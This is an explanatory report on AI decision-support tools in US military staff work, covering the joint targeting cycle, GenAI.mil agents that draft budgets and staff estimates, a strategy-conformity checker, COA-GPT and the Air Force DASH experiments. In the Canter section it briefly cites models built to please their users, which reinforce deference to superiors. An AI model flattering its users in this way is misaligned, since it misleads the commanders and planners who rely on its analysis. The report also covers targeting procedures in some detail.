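# AI decision support in military staff work and its links to targeting and operational planning

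## How a headquarters plans an operation and selects targets

AI decision support in military staff work is software that uses AI to help headquarters staff gather information, write papers, compare plans and issue orders. Some of this work concerns targets directly, but much of it involves budgets, ammunition, flight schedules and checking documents against each other. The staff who do this other work may never see a list of targets, but what they produce still informs decisions about what to attack, with which weapon and when. The American case is the best documented because the US armed forces publish much of their doctrine, the standing guidance on how they plan and fight.

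### Who does what

A headquarters consists of a commander and a staff, the officers and civilians who prepare information, plans and orders for the commander. In the U.S. Army's *ADP 5-0* (2012), a manual on running operations, the commander drives the process, and the staff help the commander understand the situation, make decisions and carry them out. An action officer is a staff member who takes a task from request to finished paper, briefing or order.

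A joint force commander leads forces from several services, with a staff divided into numbered sections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American doctrine on joint targeting, gives most of these sections a part in choosing targets. The intelligence section (J-2) sets priorities for collection and analysis, and identifies the targets whose loss would hurt the enemy most. The operations section (J-3) directs current operations and leads the planning for them, while a plans section (J-5) looks further ahead. Logistics officers (J-4) compare supply plans with the infrastructure and stocks that operations will need. A civil-military section (J-9) advises on the protection of civilians. The staff judge advocate advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the directives that limit when and how a force may fight. Army regulations place this lawyer on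 the commander's personal staff, according to the U.S. Army's *Staff Positions* (2014).

Finance staff have the least direct role in targeting. A battalion has no resource manager, and commanders at other levels provide for one when managing resources becomes a major concern. The targeting team described in the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025) includes logistics and administrative personnel but no finance officer. A budget estimate therefore affects targeting only indirectly, if at all, through the forces and stocks that the money pays for.

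### From mission to order

Planning normally begins when orders arrive from a higher headquarters, according to the U.S. Army's *FM 3-0* (2022). Suppose the order is to stop an enemy column from crossing a river. The staff first analyse the mission to establish what the higher commander wants, by when, and with which forces. They then develop several courses of action, or possible ways of carrying out the mission. One option is to destroy the bridges from the air. Another is to leave them standing and ambush the column on the near bank, because friendly troops will want to cross the same river a week later. The Army definition reprinted in The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)* lists the remaining steps as analysing and comparing the options, selecting the best one, and producing a written plan or order.

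Each section contributes a staff estimate, which assesses what the operation needs and whether it can be supported. In the U.S. publication *The Marine Corps Planning Process*, the staff uses these estimates and the commander's evaluation criteria to war-game the courses of action. The war game produces refined estimates and a set of approved courses for comparison and decision. If the logistics estimate overstates the stock of guided bombs, the bridge option will look better than it is, and the staff may have no reason to recount the bombs when comparing the courses. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that when a staff does not know the process well, early errors cause more and more trouble as planning continues.

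The commander gives guidance on what the courses of action should look like, chooses among them, and approves the order that follows. After that, commanders revise the plan through fragmentary orders, which are short orders that change part of an existing one.

### The targeting cycle

The choice of a course of action determines much of what will be targeted. The bridges are targets under the first option, but the second gives the headquarters reason to spare them. Targeting then starts from the commander's objectives and works down to particular objects and weapons. The Joint Chiefs divide it into six phases, which may overlap.

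| Phase | What the staff do | Who approves what |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | Draft objectives, target priorities and measures of success | The joint force commander approves the objectives and may delegate later approvals |
| 2. Target development | Study enemy systems, build a folder on each candidate, rank the nominated targets | A target validation authority accepts or refuses each candidate |
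| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match weapons to targets, estimate effects and collateral damage | The Secretary of Defense or the President reviews sensitive targets |
| 4. Decision and force assignment | Assign aircraft, munitions and supporting units | The joint force commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list; a target engagement authority approves strike packages |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Plan each mission, follow changes, handle targets that emerge late | The holder of engagement authority, which commanders may delegate downwards, decides on attacks |
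| 6. Combat assessment | Estimate the damage and recommend whether to strike again | The commander decides on a further strike |

Who holds these approving offices in a given operation depends partly on what the commander delegates in phase 1. The separate title of target engagement authority comes from the U.S. Marine Corps, whose own cycle follows the joint one. The outline appears to be current, since *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), still uses the 2018 joint doctrine to describe air tasking.

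Most of the paperwork is done in phase 2. An analyst who proposes one of the bridges opens an electronic folder on it, and the bridge joins a list of candidates once the folder holds enough detail. Two checks may follow. Vetting tests whether the intelligence about the bridge is accurate. It is optional because intelligence agencies lack the capacity to vet every target, and the commander does not have to follow an unfavourable result. Validation tests whether an attack on the bridge would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A target that passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some condition applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

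The air, land and sea commanders then nominate validated targets for a given period, and the staff merge these nominations into the joint integrated prioritized target list (JIPTL). Planners use this list to plan strikes. The Joint Chiefs describe the commander's approval of the list under both phase 2 and phase 4.

Protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies go on a separate no-strike list, which the Joint Chiefs insist is not a target list. In a reservation to *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Germany notes that an entity can be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed entity does not always violate the law. According to the Marine Corps, removing an entity's protection requires approval from the combatant commander, the senior officer responsible for US forces in a region or for a function.

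In phase 3, specialists calculate the type and number of weapons needed for a desired effect, which the armed forces call weaponeering. They base the calculation on the target's size, shape and hardness, the probability of damage that planners want, and delivery conditions such as altitude and angle of fall. Trained and certified staff also estimate the collateral damage. The Joint Chiefs state that the decision to strike will not rest on the casualty estimate alone, and they send cases above a set threshold to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

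The ranked list often contains more targets than the force can attack. Planners therefore estimate how far down the list the available resources will stretch and draw a cut line there. Priorities and resources change, so the force may skip targets above the line or attack some below it. For aircraft, the result is an air tasking order, the daily order that assigns aircraft, weapons, times and targets. The American planning cycle for each order takes 72 hours.

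The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which the staff plan days or weeks ahead. Dynamic targeting handles targets that emerge too late for that cycle, and it takes hours. The same general standards of intelligence and legal review apply, but the Joint Chiefs concede that the staff may know such a target in less detail before the strike.

The U.S. Marine Corps publishes a sample agenda for a targeting coordination board, the meeting at which the decision maker rules on the staff's proposals. The agenda marks six possible decisions for a single meeting: whether to attack earlier targets again, which new targets to validate, the draft ranked list, the strike packages, any request for wider authorities, and changes to the targeting guidance. An officer with that agenda approves summaries of other people's work, and the folders and spreadsheets containing that work are mostly not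 presented at the meeting.

### What counts as an AI decision-support system

Software can enter at almost any of these steps. Broadly, an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) uses AI to gather data, produce insights or options and help carry out a human's decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco find no single clean definition in the literature and offer a stricter one, under which an AI-DSS performs all of six functions:

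- Ingest: it takes in data of many kinds, from imagery and sensor reports to logistics figures and briefing slides, and keeps a knowledge base up to date.
- Generate: it produces information for a particular user. A logistics planner, for example, might see which units are likely to run short of ammunition and how to resupply them.
- Enable: it lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows.
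- Automate: it performs some of the steps that follow a decision, such as preparing a fragmentary order. In the Maven Smart System (MSS), the US military's main software of this kind, human approval triggers the transfer of target data and fire orders to artillery units.
- Share: it gives other authorised users access to the knowledge base, in whole or in part.
- Interface: it exchanges data directly with existing military systems, so that nobody has to retype them.

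A strict reading of this definition excludes a chatbot that only drafts memoranda, because it doesn't send orders or connect to other systems. Its drafts can still end up in a system that does.

An autonomous weapon, as usually defined, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention once activated (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). With an AI-DSS, a person is supposed to make those decisions. This distinction concerns who decides, and leaves open how much of the decision's content came from software. According to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, MSS hosts AI-enabled tools for fusing intelligence, generating and ranking courses of action, matching weapons and units, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes afterwards. These tools cover most of the targeting cycle.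 Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when in some cases the software appears to weaken it.

### Four routes from staff work to a strike

Staff work that does not select targets can still affect targeting decisions in four ways. First, the priorities in the objectives and plans that the staff draft inform the ranking of the target list. Second, resources such as ammunition, aircraft, crews and fuel determine how many of the ranked targets the force can attack and when. Third, information that one section enters in shared data, such as a building's use or a unit's position, can end up in another section's folders and estimates. Fourth, a draft document becomes an order when a commander approves it and the headquarters issues it to the units that must act on it.

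None of these routes depends on AI. Headquarters have worked this way for decades with telephones, slides and spreadsheets, and an officer's mistake could pass along any of the routes. Software changes how fast the material moves and how many people handle it.

### One plan for office and combat software

The US Department of Defense (DOD), since rebranded the Department of War, now plans AI for office work and AI for combat together. In the department's AI strategy of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "Pace-Setting Projects" in three groups.

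The warfighting group has three projects. Swarm Forge tests new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities, and Ender's Foundry develops simulations. Agent Network is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out multi-step tasks for a user, and the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result. The two intelligence projects are Open Arsenal, which is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours rather than years, and Project Grant, which concerns deterrence. The enterprise group, which covers the department's general business, contains GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models to about three million military and civilian personnel, and Enterprise Agents, a playbook for building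 agents that take over administrative workflows.

Agent Network is the project that most clearly links staff work to strikes, since it includes campaign planning, which is staff work. The shorter announcement, the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*, mentions only "battle management agents" and omits the planning role.

Hegseth directed the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), the department's central AI office, to give programmes across the department access to the infrastructure, data and models that any of the seven projects unlocks. The CDAO may release any DOD data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines, and anyone who refuses its data requests must justify the refusal within seven days. These rules bear on an obstacle that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco rank above software development: much of the data that an AI-DSS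 would need sits in the slides and home-made spreadsheets of individual units.

Enterprise Agents and Agent Network belong to the same plan, but that is weaker evidence of a link between staff work and targeting than a shared system would be. The memorandum does not require papers written with Enterprise Agents to feed Agent Network, or describe how the two would connect. It does hold both to the same standard of performance. Every project reports monthly on how quickly it deploys and how much it shortens the time a task takes, and Hegseth tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He makes no exception for Agent Network, whose agents will work on the kill chain.

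## AI agents for budgets, staff papers and checks of proposed actions

GenAI.mil covers the office side of Hegseth's plan. DOD opened the platform in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models and certified its tools for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (DefenseScoop, 2025). Staff can therefore load contracts or maintenance records into it, but not classified war plans. On 31 August 2026, DOD announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

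In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets users build their own agents by describing what they want in ordinary language. Kelly (2026), writing for Google in *Gemini for Government*, gave modest examples, such as drafting award submissions or breaking a large goal into a checklist. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* gives more ambitious examples, in which comptrollers, the officials who manage budgets, can build apps to analyse financial data, and users can share an agent with their whole team at once.

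The March release also included eight ready-made agents. One summarises meetings, another builds budgets, and a third checks proposed actions against the national defence strategy. Agents that draft staff estimates were soon among the most popular on the platform, according to an unnamed Pentagon official in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks*.

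### What goes in and what comes out

DOD has announced what these agents are for but has said little about how they work. Gemini on GenAI.mil uses retrieval-augmented generation, and the agents presumably do too. The software searches the user's documents and Google Search results for passages related to the request, then gives them to the model along with the agent's standing instructions. The model uses these passages to generate an answer. DOD and Google claim that this greatly reduces the risk of invented facts. It does not correct wrong or outdated figures in the documents themselves, which the model may copy into the draft.

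The table sets out the probable workings of three agents, inferred from their tasks and from ordinary staff practice.

| Agent | What goes in | What the model does | What comes out | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget builder | Last year's budget, price lists, requests from units | Extracts quantities and prices, groups them, drafts justifications | A draft budget with explanatory text | The comptroller, then the officials who approve or cut it |
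| Strategy checker | A draft proposal and the text of the strategy | Finds related passages and compares aims and wording | A list of matches, gaps and apparent conflicts | The action officer, then possibly the senior official who receives the proposal |
| Staff-estimate drafter | An outline of the mission, unit data, earlier estimates and reports | Fills in the standard headings from those sources | A draft staff estimate | The head of the section, then the planners and the commander |

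There is a good case for using AI agents to help with estimates. *The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, describes the running estimate, which a staff section keeps up to date during an operation, as the basic unit of staff work. It also cites an Army finding that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staff present raw data instead of analysis. An agent that turns forty pages of supply reports into two pages of conclusions would address this problem, provided the conclusions are right.

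The quality of the strategy checker's output is limited by the policy text it works from, and DOD has been adding more of that text to the platform. In 2020 the department's AI staff were developing a policy analysis tool, GAMECHANGER, and AI.mil's *Business Process Transformation Mission* (2020) lists automated policy review among its aims. The tool became a search engine for more than 50,000 defence policy documents. On 26 June 2026 the CDAO (2026) retired the separate application and gave users a trial version of the search on GenAI.mil. Officers can now use the same platform to look up the governing directive and draft the paper that has to comply with it.

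### Where automation fits in an action officer's work

*Automating the Action Officer* (Canter, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what such agents could take over. Samuel Canter is a civilian strategic planner at the Pentagon who has also worked as an action officer in the White House and the intelligence community. He divides an action officer's work into five stages (requirement, assignment, analysis, deliverable and implementation) and applies them to a task he once received, which failed at every stage. The task was to merge separate streams of operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision-support tool by a fixed date.

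The requirement came in a memo that the department's deputy signed days before leaving office, and the memo named no points of contact. Software could have prompted the deputy for the missing details. It could also start predictable work, such as an annual report required by law, and Canter sees little downside in that. But he insists that a person must own each task, so that there is an unbroken chain of responsibility from the action officer back to the executive who asked for the work.

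Several offices also received the task by mistake, and it was weeks overdue when it reached him. Canter expects software to be consistently better than people at assigning tasks, because an agent with access to organisation charts and regulations can quickly match a task to the right office and pass unusual cases to a human.

Canter considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. His task proposed something new, so it had no precedent to copy and needed original thought and some scepticism. He cites research in which AI tools weakened people's critical thinking. He wants officers to work out the core questions for themselves before they open the tool, because a staff that skips this step can't explain how it reached its conclusions. He also worries that models built to please their users will worsen the problem in hierarchies where subordinates already tend to agree with the boss. He would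 find an agent that criticises the plan more useful than one that helps to write it.

Agents can save time on preparing deliverables, for example by adapting talking points to the way a particular official speaks. Canter's deliverables, however, depended on technical infrastructure that did not exist, which better drafting would not have supplied. During implementation, agents can request progress updates and merge the replies into a status report. Canter's task had detailed measures of progress but no standing body to oversee it.

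Canter concludes that automation would have improved the assignment and the analysis but would not have saved the project. He writes that too much automation would more likely have "digitally legitimized a bad idea". This is one practitioner's interpretation of one failure, and he has no measurements to support it. His stages still help classify the agents on GenAI.mil. Officials present the estimate drafter as a writing aid, which would put it at the deliverable stage. But a staff estimate is mostly analysis, so an officer who starts from the agent's draft skips the independent thinking that Canter wants done first.

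Canter cites research in which AI mainly improved the efficiency of employees with weaker skills and less experience. In a headquarters, such people are probably also the least likely to notice a wrong planning figure.

### Fitting the strategy and being a good idea

"Review" in this work can mean either a conformity check or a review on the merits. A conformity check, which is what the strategy checker does, compares a proposal with a text, such as the national defence strategy, and reports whether they agree. A review on the merits assesses whether the proposal is lawful and wise, and whether the force can carry it out.

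For example, a proposal to station a missile battery on an allied island to deter attacks on shipping would conform to a strategy that gives priority to deterrence in that region. But the host government may refuse the battery, the island's only port may be too shallow for the ships that would carry it, or a rival may take the deployment as preparation for an attack and move first. The strategy doesn't contain this information, so no model, however capable, could find these problems by comparing the proposal with it. A proposal to keep the battery at home and send a frigate could fit the same passage equally well, and the check would give the commander no reason to prefer either.

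The check can also rate a sound proposal poorly, because officials write strategies years ahead and may not foresee the right action in a crisis. An officer who gets an unfavourable result might drop the idea or reword it until it matches. Strategy documents are easy to imitate, so a proposal that borrows enough of their vocabulary may look well aligned even though the proposed action has not changed.

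Joint targeting doctrine already separates these questions, since validation tests an attack's legality as well as its fit with the commander's guidance. A lawyer assessing an attack needs facts about the place, the people near it and the expected military advantage. A logistician needs quantities and dates. Someone also has to weigh the alternatives and take responsibility for the choice. DOD could build more agents for the legal and logistical questions, and these might be useful, but each would need its own evidence, which a pass from the strategy checker would not provide.

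Canter's failed task shows that a proposal can fit the strategy and still be unworkable. Hegseth's current AI strategy strongly favours sharing data across the department, so a project to merge reporting streams would probably have passed a check against it. The project would still have failed because the infrastructure was missing. Such a check becomes riskier as a paper moves up the hierarchy, because a senior official who sees "reviewed against the national defence strategy" on a cover sheet may assume that someone has also assessed the merits.

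A conformity check can be enough when the reference text contains the answer. GovExec (2026), in sponsored content, describes Quartermaster AI, a set of four agents that compare military parts orders with stock numbers and test eligibility and compatibility. The user sees four options: automatic approval, a proposed alternative, human review or automatic rejection. A good catalogue can settle whether a pump fits a vehicle, but not whether a unit short of tyres should be ordering pumps. If orders are approved automatically, perhaps nobody will consider the unit's priorities.

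Breaking Defense stresses that the estimate agents only draft, and that a human should review the result before submitting it. This does not specify what kind of review the human should perform. An officer can check that every heading is filled and every number matches its source without asking whether the source was the right one. *The Machine Staff* argues that reviewing a polished recommendation at speed is a different mental task from building one. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, makes careful review harder.

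### How an unclassified paper reaches an operation

GenAI.mil's restriction to unclassified material mostly limits what users can put into it. Its output can still reach war plans, because an officer can transfer an unclassified figure or paragraph to a classified network.

Suppose the headquarters in the river example is considering the ambush on the near bank. A battalion with 100 armoured vehicles would have to drive 150 kilometres to get there, and its vehicles and fuel tankers hold 50,000 litres. A logistics officer asks the agent to draft the fuel paragraph of the staff estimate and attaches an old after-action report, in which similar vehicles used 2.5 litres per kilometre. The agent multiplies 100 vehicles by 150 kilometres by 2.5 litres and gets 37,500 litres, which appears to leave the battalion 12,500 litres to spare.

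The old report described a march on paved roads. This route crosses wet fields, where each vehicle uses 4 litres per kilometre, so the battalion actually needs 60,000 litres. It would run out of fuel after 125 kilometres, 25 kilometres short of the river.

A reviewer could repeat the multiplication and find it correct, or open the report and find the figure of 2.5 there. The strategy checker would not flag the mistake either. An officer who knows the ground, or who asks what kind of march the report described, would quickly catch it. If nobody does, the commander sees two workable options, chooses the ambush and leaves the bridges standing. The classified plan then contains the figure, probably without the exchange that produced it.

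The estimate affects the operation within days. A budget takes years to have an effect, because the military must first sign contracts and then wait for the hardware. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that some parts for weapon systems take two to five years to procure, produce and deliver, according to October 2026 remarks by Adarryl Roberts, chief information officer of the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys much of the military's supplies. Suppose a budget agent carries over last year's price for a guided bomb that now costs 20 per cent more. The approved sum will buy a sixth fewer bombs than planned, and a headquarters several years later will have to draw the cut line higher on its target list. Many people examine a large munitions budget before then and have time to find the error. Most budgets that staff draft on GenAI.mil probably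 have nothing to do with munitions.

The strategy checker could affect targeting by influencing how planners rank their objectives. For example, a planner might draft objectives that put an enemy's ports ahead of its airfields. The agent reports that the ports match a passage in the strategy about preventing invasion by sea, and finds nothing comparable on airfields. The planner keeps that order, and the commander approves it. When the staff later merge the target nominations, port cranes and fuel jetties move up the ranked list and hangars move down, even though no one asked the agent about targets. This is the most direct of the three links, because target priorities follow from the objectives. It is still hypothetical, because officials have described the checker's purpose but have not reported its use on operational objectives.

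A more general version of this argument predates the platform. *AI Enabled Decisions* (E-International Relations, 2022) argues that military decisions are the outputs of a process, so AI inside the process changes the result even when a human makes the final choice. The article compares this to swapping one spice for another in a recipe. The comparison is fair but limited, because a headquarters can send back a bad estimate more easily than a cook can remove a spice from a dish.

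The way DOD organises its work is also bringing office and combat software closer together. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a DOD task force, said in remarks reported by MeriTalk in November 2026 that it embeds technical experts with operational units, where they build tools on GenAI.mil, MSS and the department's War Data Platform. The same few people may therefore work on both a unit's paperwork and its targeting system. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said in March that the Google agents would start on unclassified networks, because most users are there, and then move to classified and top secret ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Canter expects unclassified work to stay ahead for now, because classified networks are physically separate and built differently.

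Combining unclassified files can also produce something sensitive. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the software company Broadcom, described to MeriTalk's audience a hypothetical AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment information, each properly protected. If a user asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment of military weaknesses that appeared in none of the files. Lee's company sells security products, but his point holds for any agent that drafts a staff estimate, because drafting one requires combining such data.

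### Users, training and claimed savings

The platform has grown quickly, although officials count its users in different ways.

| Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 AI users | Michael |
| February 2026 | Over 1 million unique users | DOD |
| April 2026 | Over 1.2 million users; 103,000 agents | DOD officials |
| June 2026 | 1.5 million people "using AI every day" | Michael |
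| June 2026 | Over 1.3 million unique users; 77 million prompts | Hegseth |
| Late June 2026 | Over 1.6 million people have used the platform | CDAO |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million users in one week | DOD's top AI official |

MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reported the February count, and DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* reported the April user count. Michael's remarks come from DefenseScoop (2026), and Hegseth's figures come from AFCEA's *GenAI.mil*, an article sponsored by Google. Graham (2026) reported the September figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

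The two June statements are hard to reconcile. Hegseth's numbers work out to about 59 prompts per user over six months, or one every three days. Michael may have been counting other AI tools as well, or using "every day" loosely. The September figure is more informative than most of the others because it covers a fixed week rather than everyone who has ever logged in.

Agents were a smaller part of this activity than the headlines implied. Users built the 103,000 agents in under five weeks, but the official who gave Breaking Defense that number also reported 1.1 million sessions, or about 11 per agent. A session is one person using one agent once. At 180,000 sessions a week, at most 15 per cent of the platform's users ran an agent in an average week. Popular agents account for thousands of sessions each, so many of the rest were probably experiments that their makers soon dropped.

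Training has lagged behind use. About 26,000 people had received training by spring 2026, roughly 2 per cent of users. Google and the CDAO hold regular sessions, but Canter warns that agencies will be tempted to ignore training because the tools are so easy to start using. He wants staff to learn at least how models work, how to recognise their errors and how to avoid automation bias.

The claimed time savings are large, and all the claims come from people who run, promote or sell the tools. Michael says reports to Congress that took 200 staff hours now take five, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Hetrick says one agent cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, and another cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The CDAO claims users have shortened many tasks from months to days. None of these claims came with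 an explanation of how the time was measured or a count of the hours people later spent correcting the drafts.

Jacob Glassman, a senior official in the department's research directorate, told a similar story in April. A team that had lost staff used GenAI.mil to write a report for Congress, and came back about a week later calling it their best in five years. Glassman did not identify the report, and the praise came from the team that wrote it. He acknowledged that there might not be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when Microsoft Word replaced typewriters. He said staff were using the tool because the department had lost good people through a resignation programme while the war with Iran added to the workload. Staff shortages make automated drafting attractive, but they also leave fewer experienced officers to check the drafts.

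Early users gave the platform mixed reviews, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Some praised it for memos and slides. Others doubted that it could do much more, or feared that the Google Search results it includes by default would contaminate its answers. Officials answer safety questions partly by pointing to the platform's security authorisation. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT likewise went through months of security testing before DOD approved it for unclassified work. Such tests concern the protection of information and would not reveal errors such as a fuel rate taken from the wrong kind of road.

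Robert Malpass, one of the CDAO's deputies, said the office has a team that evaluates the reliability of AI workflows. But The Next Web reported that, as of June, the department had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or internal assessments of GenAI.mil's output, and there appears to have been no independent evaluation since. The closest outside review is by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, which examined the department's arrangements for responsible AI but did not test the platform. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) summarises the GAO's report of 14 October. The CDAO division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible AI plan remained incomplete as of April. A working council on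 responsible AI did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, partly because the division was busy writing guidance for generative AI. CDAO officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during their office's reorganisation.

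## AI that drafts and compares courses of action

Planners use the staff estimates to draft a few courses of action, then compare them for the commander. Several American projects now give part of this work to language models, the AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This gives the models some influence over what the force attacks.

### How a language-model planner works

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) give a full public description of such a planner, which they built for the US Army Research Laboratory. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo instead of training their own model, and supplied the military knowledge in the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers. The process has five steps.

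1. Standing instructions give the model its role, a few lines of doctrine and a strict rule that every friendly unit must receive one command. Only two commands exist. A unit can move to a point and fight whatever it meets on the way, or it can attack one particular enemy unit.
2. The user adds the mission, the terrain and the forces. In the test, the mission was to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective on the far side. The terrain description gave the coordinates of four bridges, and a data file gave each unit's number, type, side and position. A second version, built on a model that can process images, also received a satellite picture with the units drawn on it.
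3. The model writes a plan with a name, a short description of the strategy and a command for each unit. The description has to explain why the plan is feasible, worth its cost and risk, able to accomplish the mission, and clearly different from any other option.
4. The program draws the plan on a map. The user asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model writes a new version.
5. When the user approves the plan, the program plays it out several times in a simulation and reports a score and the losses on each side.

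The user approves the plan before the simulation runs, based on the map and the model's own description. The model can therefore describe a plan as feasible before anyone has calculated whether it is. A headquarters could run the simulation earlier and revise the plan based on its score. Goecks and Waytowich favour early analysis of this kind, but their experiment did not test it.

### The 2024 test and the system's present state

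The simulation was a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, with 16 friendly units and 17 enemy units. The enemy was an undemanding opponent because its ground units took up fixed positions at the crossings and fired when a friendly unit came within range, while its aviation unit flew a set patrol.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans with each version of the system and ran each plan ten times. The game is mostly deterministic, so repeating a plan adds little information, and the effective sample is closer to five than to 50. The human feedback was two scripted requests. One was for both friendly aviation units to engage enemy aviation. The other was for the scout to go to one bridge and the ground force, in two groups, to go against the enemy artillery. Whoever writes the second request already has most of a plan in mind and deserves some of the credit for the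 improvement that followed.

Without any feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT on average beat earlier AI systems that had learned the scenario by trial and error. The best of those systems had needed 112,000 simulated battles. After feedback, the best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4 per cent of the mean score of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times. The expert steered the units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and could not change it. COA-GPT's main weakness was that it lost more of its own units than the expert or the earlier systems did, and Goecks and Waytowich suggest that its fixed orders were the reason.

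This was a good result for a general-purpose model in 2024, but it covered only one scenario. The model was also prompted for a single course of action at a time, so nobody tested whether it could produce several substantially different options or help a commander compare them.

The scoring also leaves out a lot. A plan earned ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that crossed a bridge, and lost ten for each friendly unit destroyed or driven back across. A plan that destroys eight enemy units and loses five therefore gets the same 30 points for combat as one that destroys four and loses one, though a commander with no reserves would not treat them as equal. The published scoring rules include nothing for civilians, ammunition or the state of the bridges afterwards.

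In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, warns against planning by numbers and uses COA-GPT as his main case. He recalls the American body count in Vietnam, for which units exaggerated enemy losses to please their superiors. In a later study, only 2 per cent of American commanders considered the count an effective measure of success. Subordinates cannot inflate a simulated score in this way, but it has the same bias towards things that are easy to count. Gallitelli still accepts that force ratios and casualty estimates help planners who also weigh morale, training and surprise.

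COA-GPT has since moved from a game to a field exercise. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes it as an experimental testbed at Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large exercise held in California from 17 to 29 July. Leaders at several levels can now show the software what they intend by drawing on a shared map, and researchers can swap in new AI components without rebuilding the system. The Army says the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but it published this claim midway through the exercise and gave no test results. The claim presumably refers to the first draft, since even in the 2024 test a final plan took a few minutes once a person had commented on it. The laboratory intends to study how generative AI changes planning staffs' duties and which skills planners will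 need.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force compared machines with serving personnel more directly in three short experiments in Las Vegas, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, summarised all three in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*.

DASH 2 was about choosing a weapon for a target that had already been identified. Six company teams and one military team watched crews work without AI, and within two weeks built tools to help them. At the end, crews using the tools competed against crews without them, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*.

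The task in DASH 3 was broader. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* describes how seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on "battle courses of action", sequences of actions that serve the commander's intent. For example, a bomber may have several routes to its target, each with its own risks and need for tankers, jamming and reconnaissance.

| Experiment | Task | Result with AI | Result without AI |
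|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, first half of 2025 | Battle management decisions | Average decision time fell sevenfold | No separate figure |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | Under 10 seconds; accuracy "on par" with humans | About 16 minutes |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Draft a battle course of action | Under a minute; 97% of the best tool's options viable | About 19 minutes; 48% of options viable |

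In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need nearly 17 hours to read one company's output, so that many solutions are useful only if something else sorts them first.

Some of the solutions were wrong in ways that a quick reader could miss. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force representative on the team that led the experiments. He said the software took about eight seconds to offer ten options where the operators offered three, but that its options weren't necessarily "completely viable". He gave the example of the software matching an infrared-guided weapon to a target without allowing for cloud, which can blind the sensor. The match would look reasonable to someone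 who hadn't checked the forecast.

The U.S. Department of War reported that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a set of 300 options would contain 90 invalid ones. The department also found that accuracy was "on par" with humans, but this is hard to interpret because the department gave no percentage for the humans.

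### What the 97 per cent compares

The DASH 3 comparison sets the best of six AI tools against the human participants in general. Choosing the best tool after seeing the results inflates the AI figure. If six equally good tools each produced 20 plans, and each plan had an 80 per cent chance of being viable, the top score would be about 91 per cent on average, through luck alone. Luck could not account for a gap of 49 percentage points, but the machines had other advantages too. Colonel John Ohlund, whose team ran the experiment, described several of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

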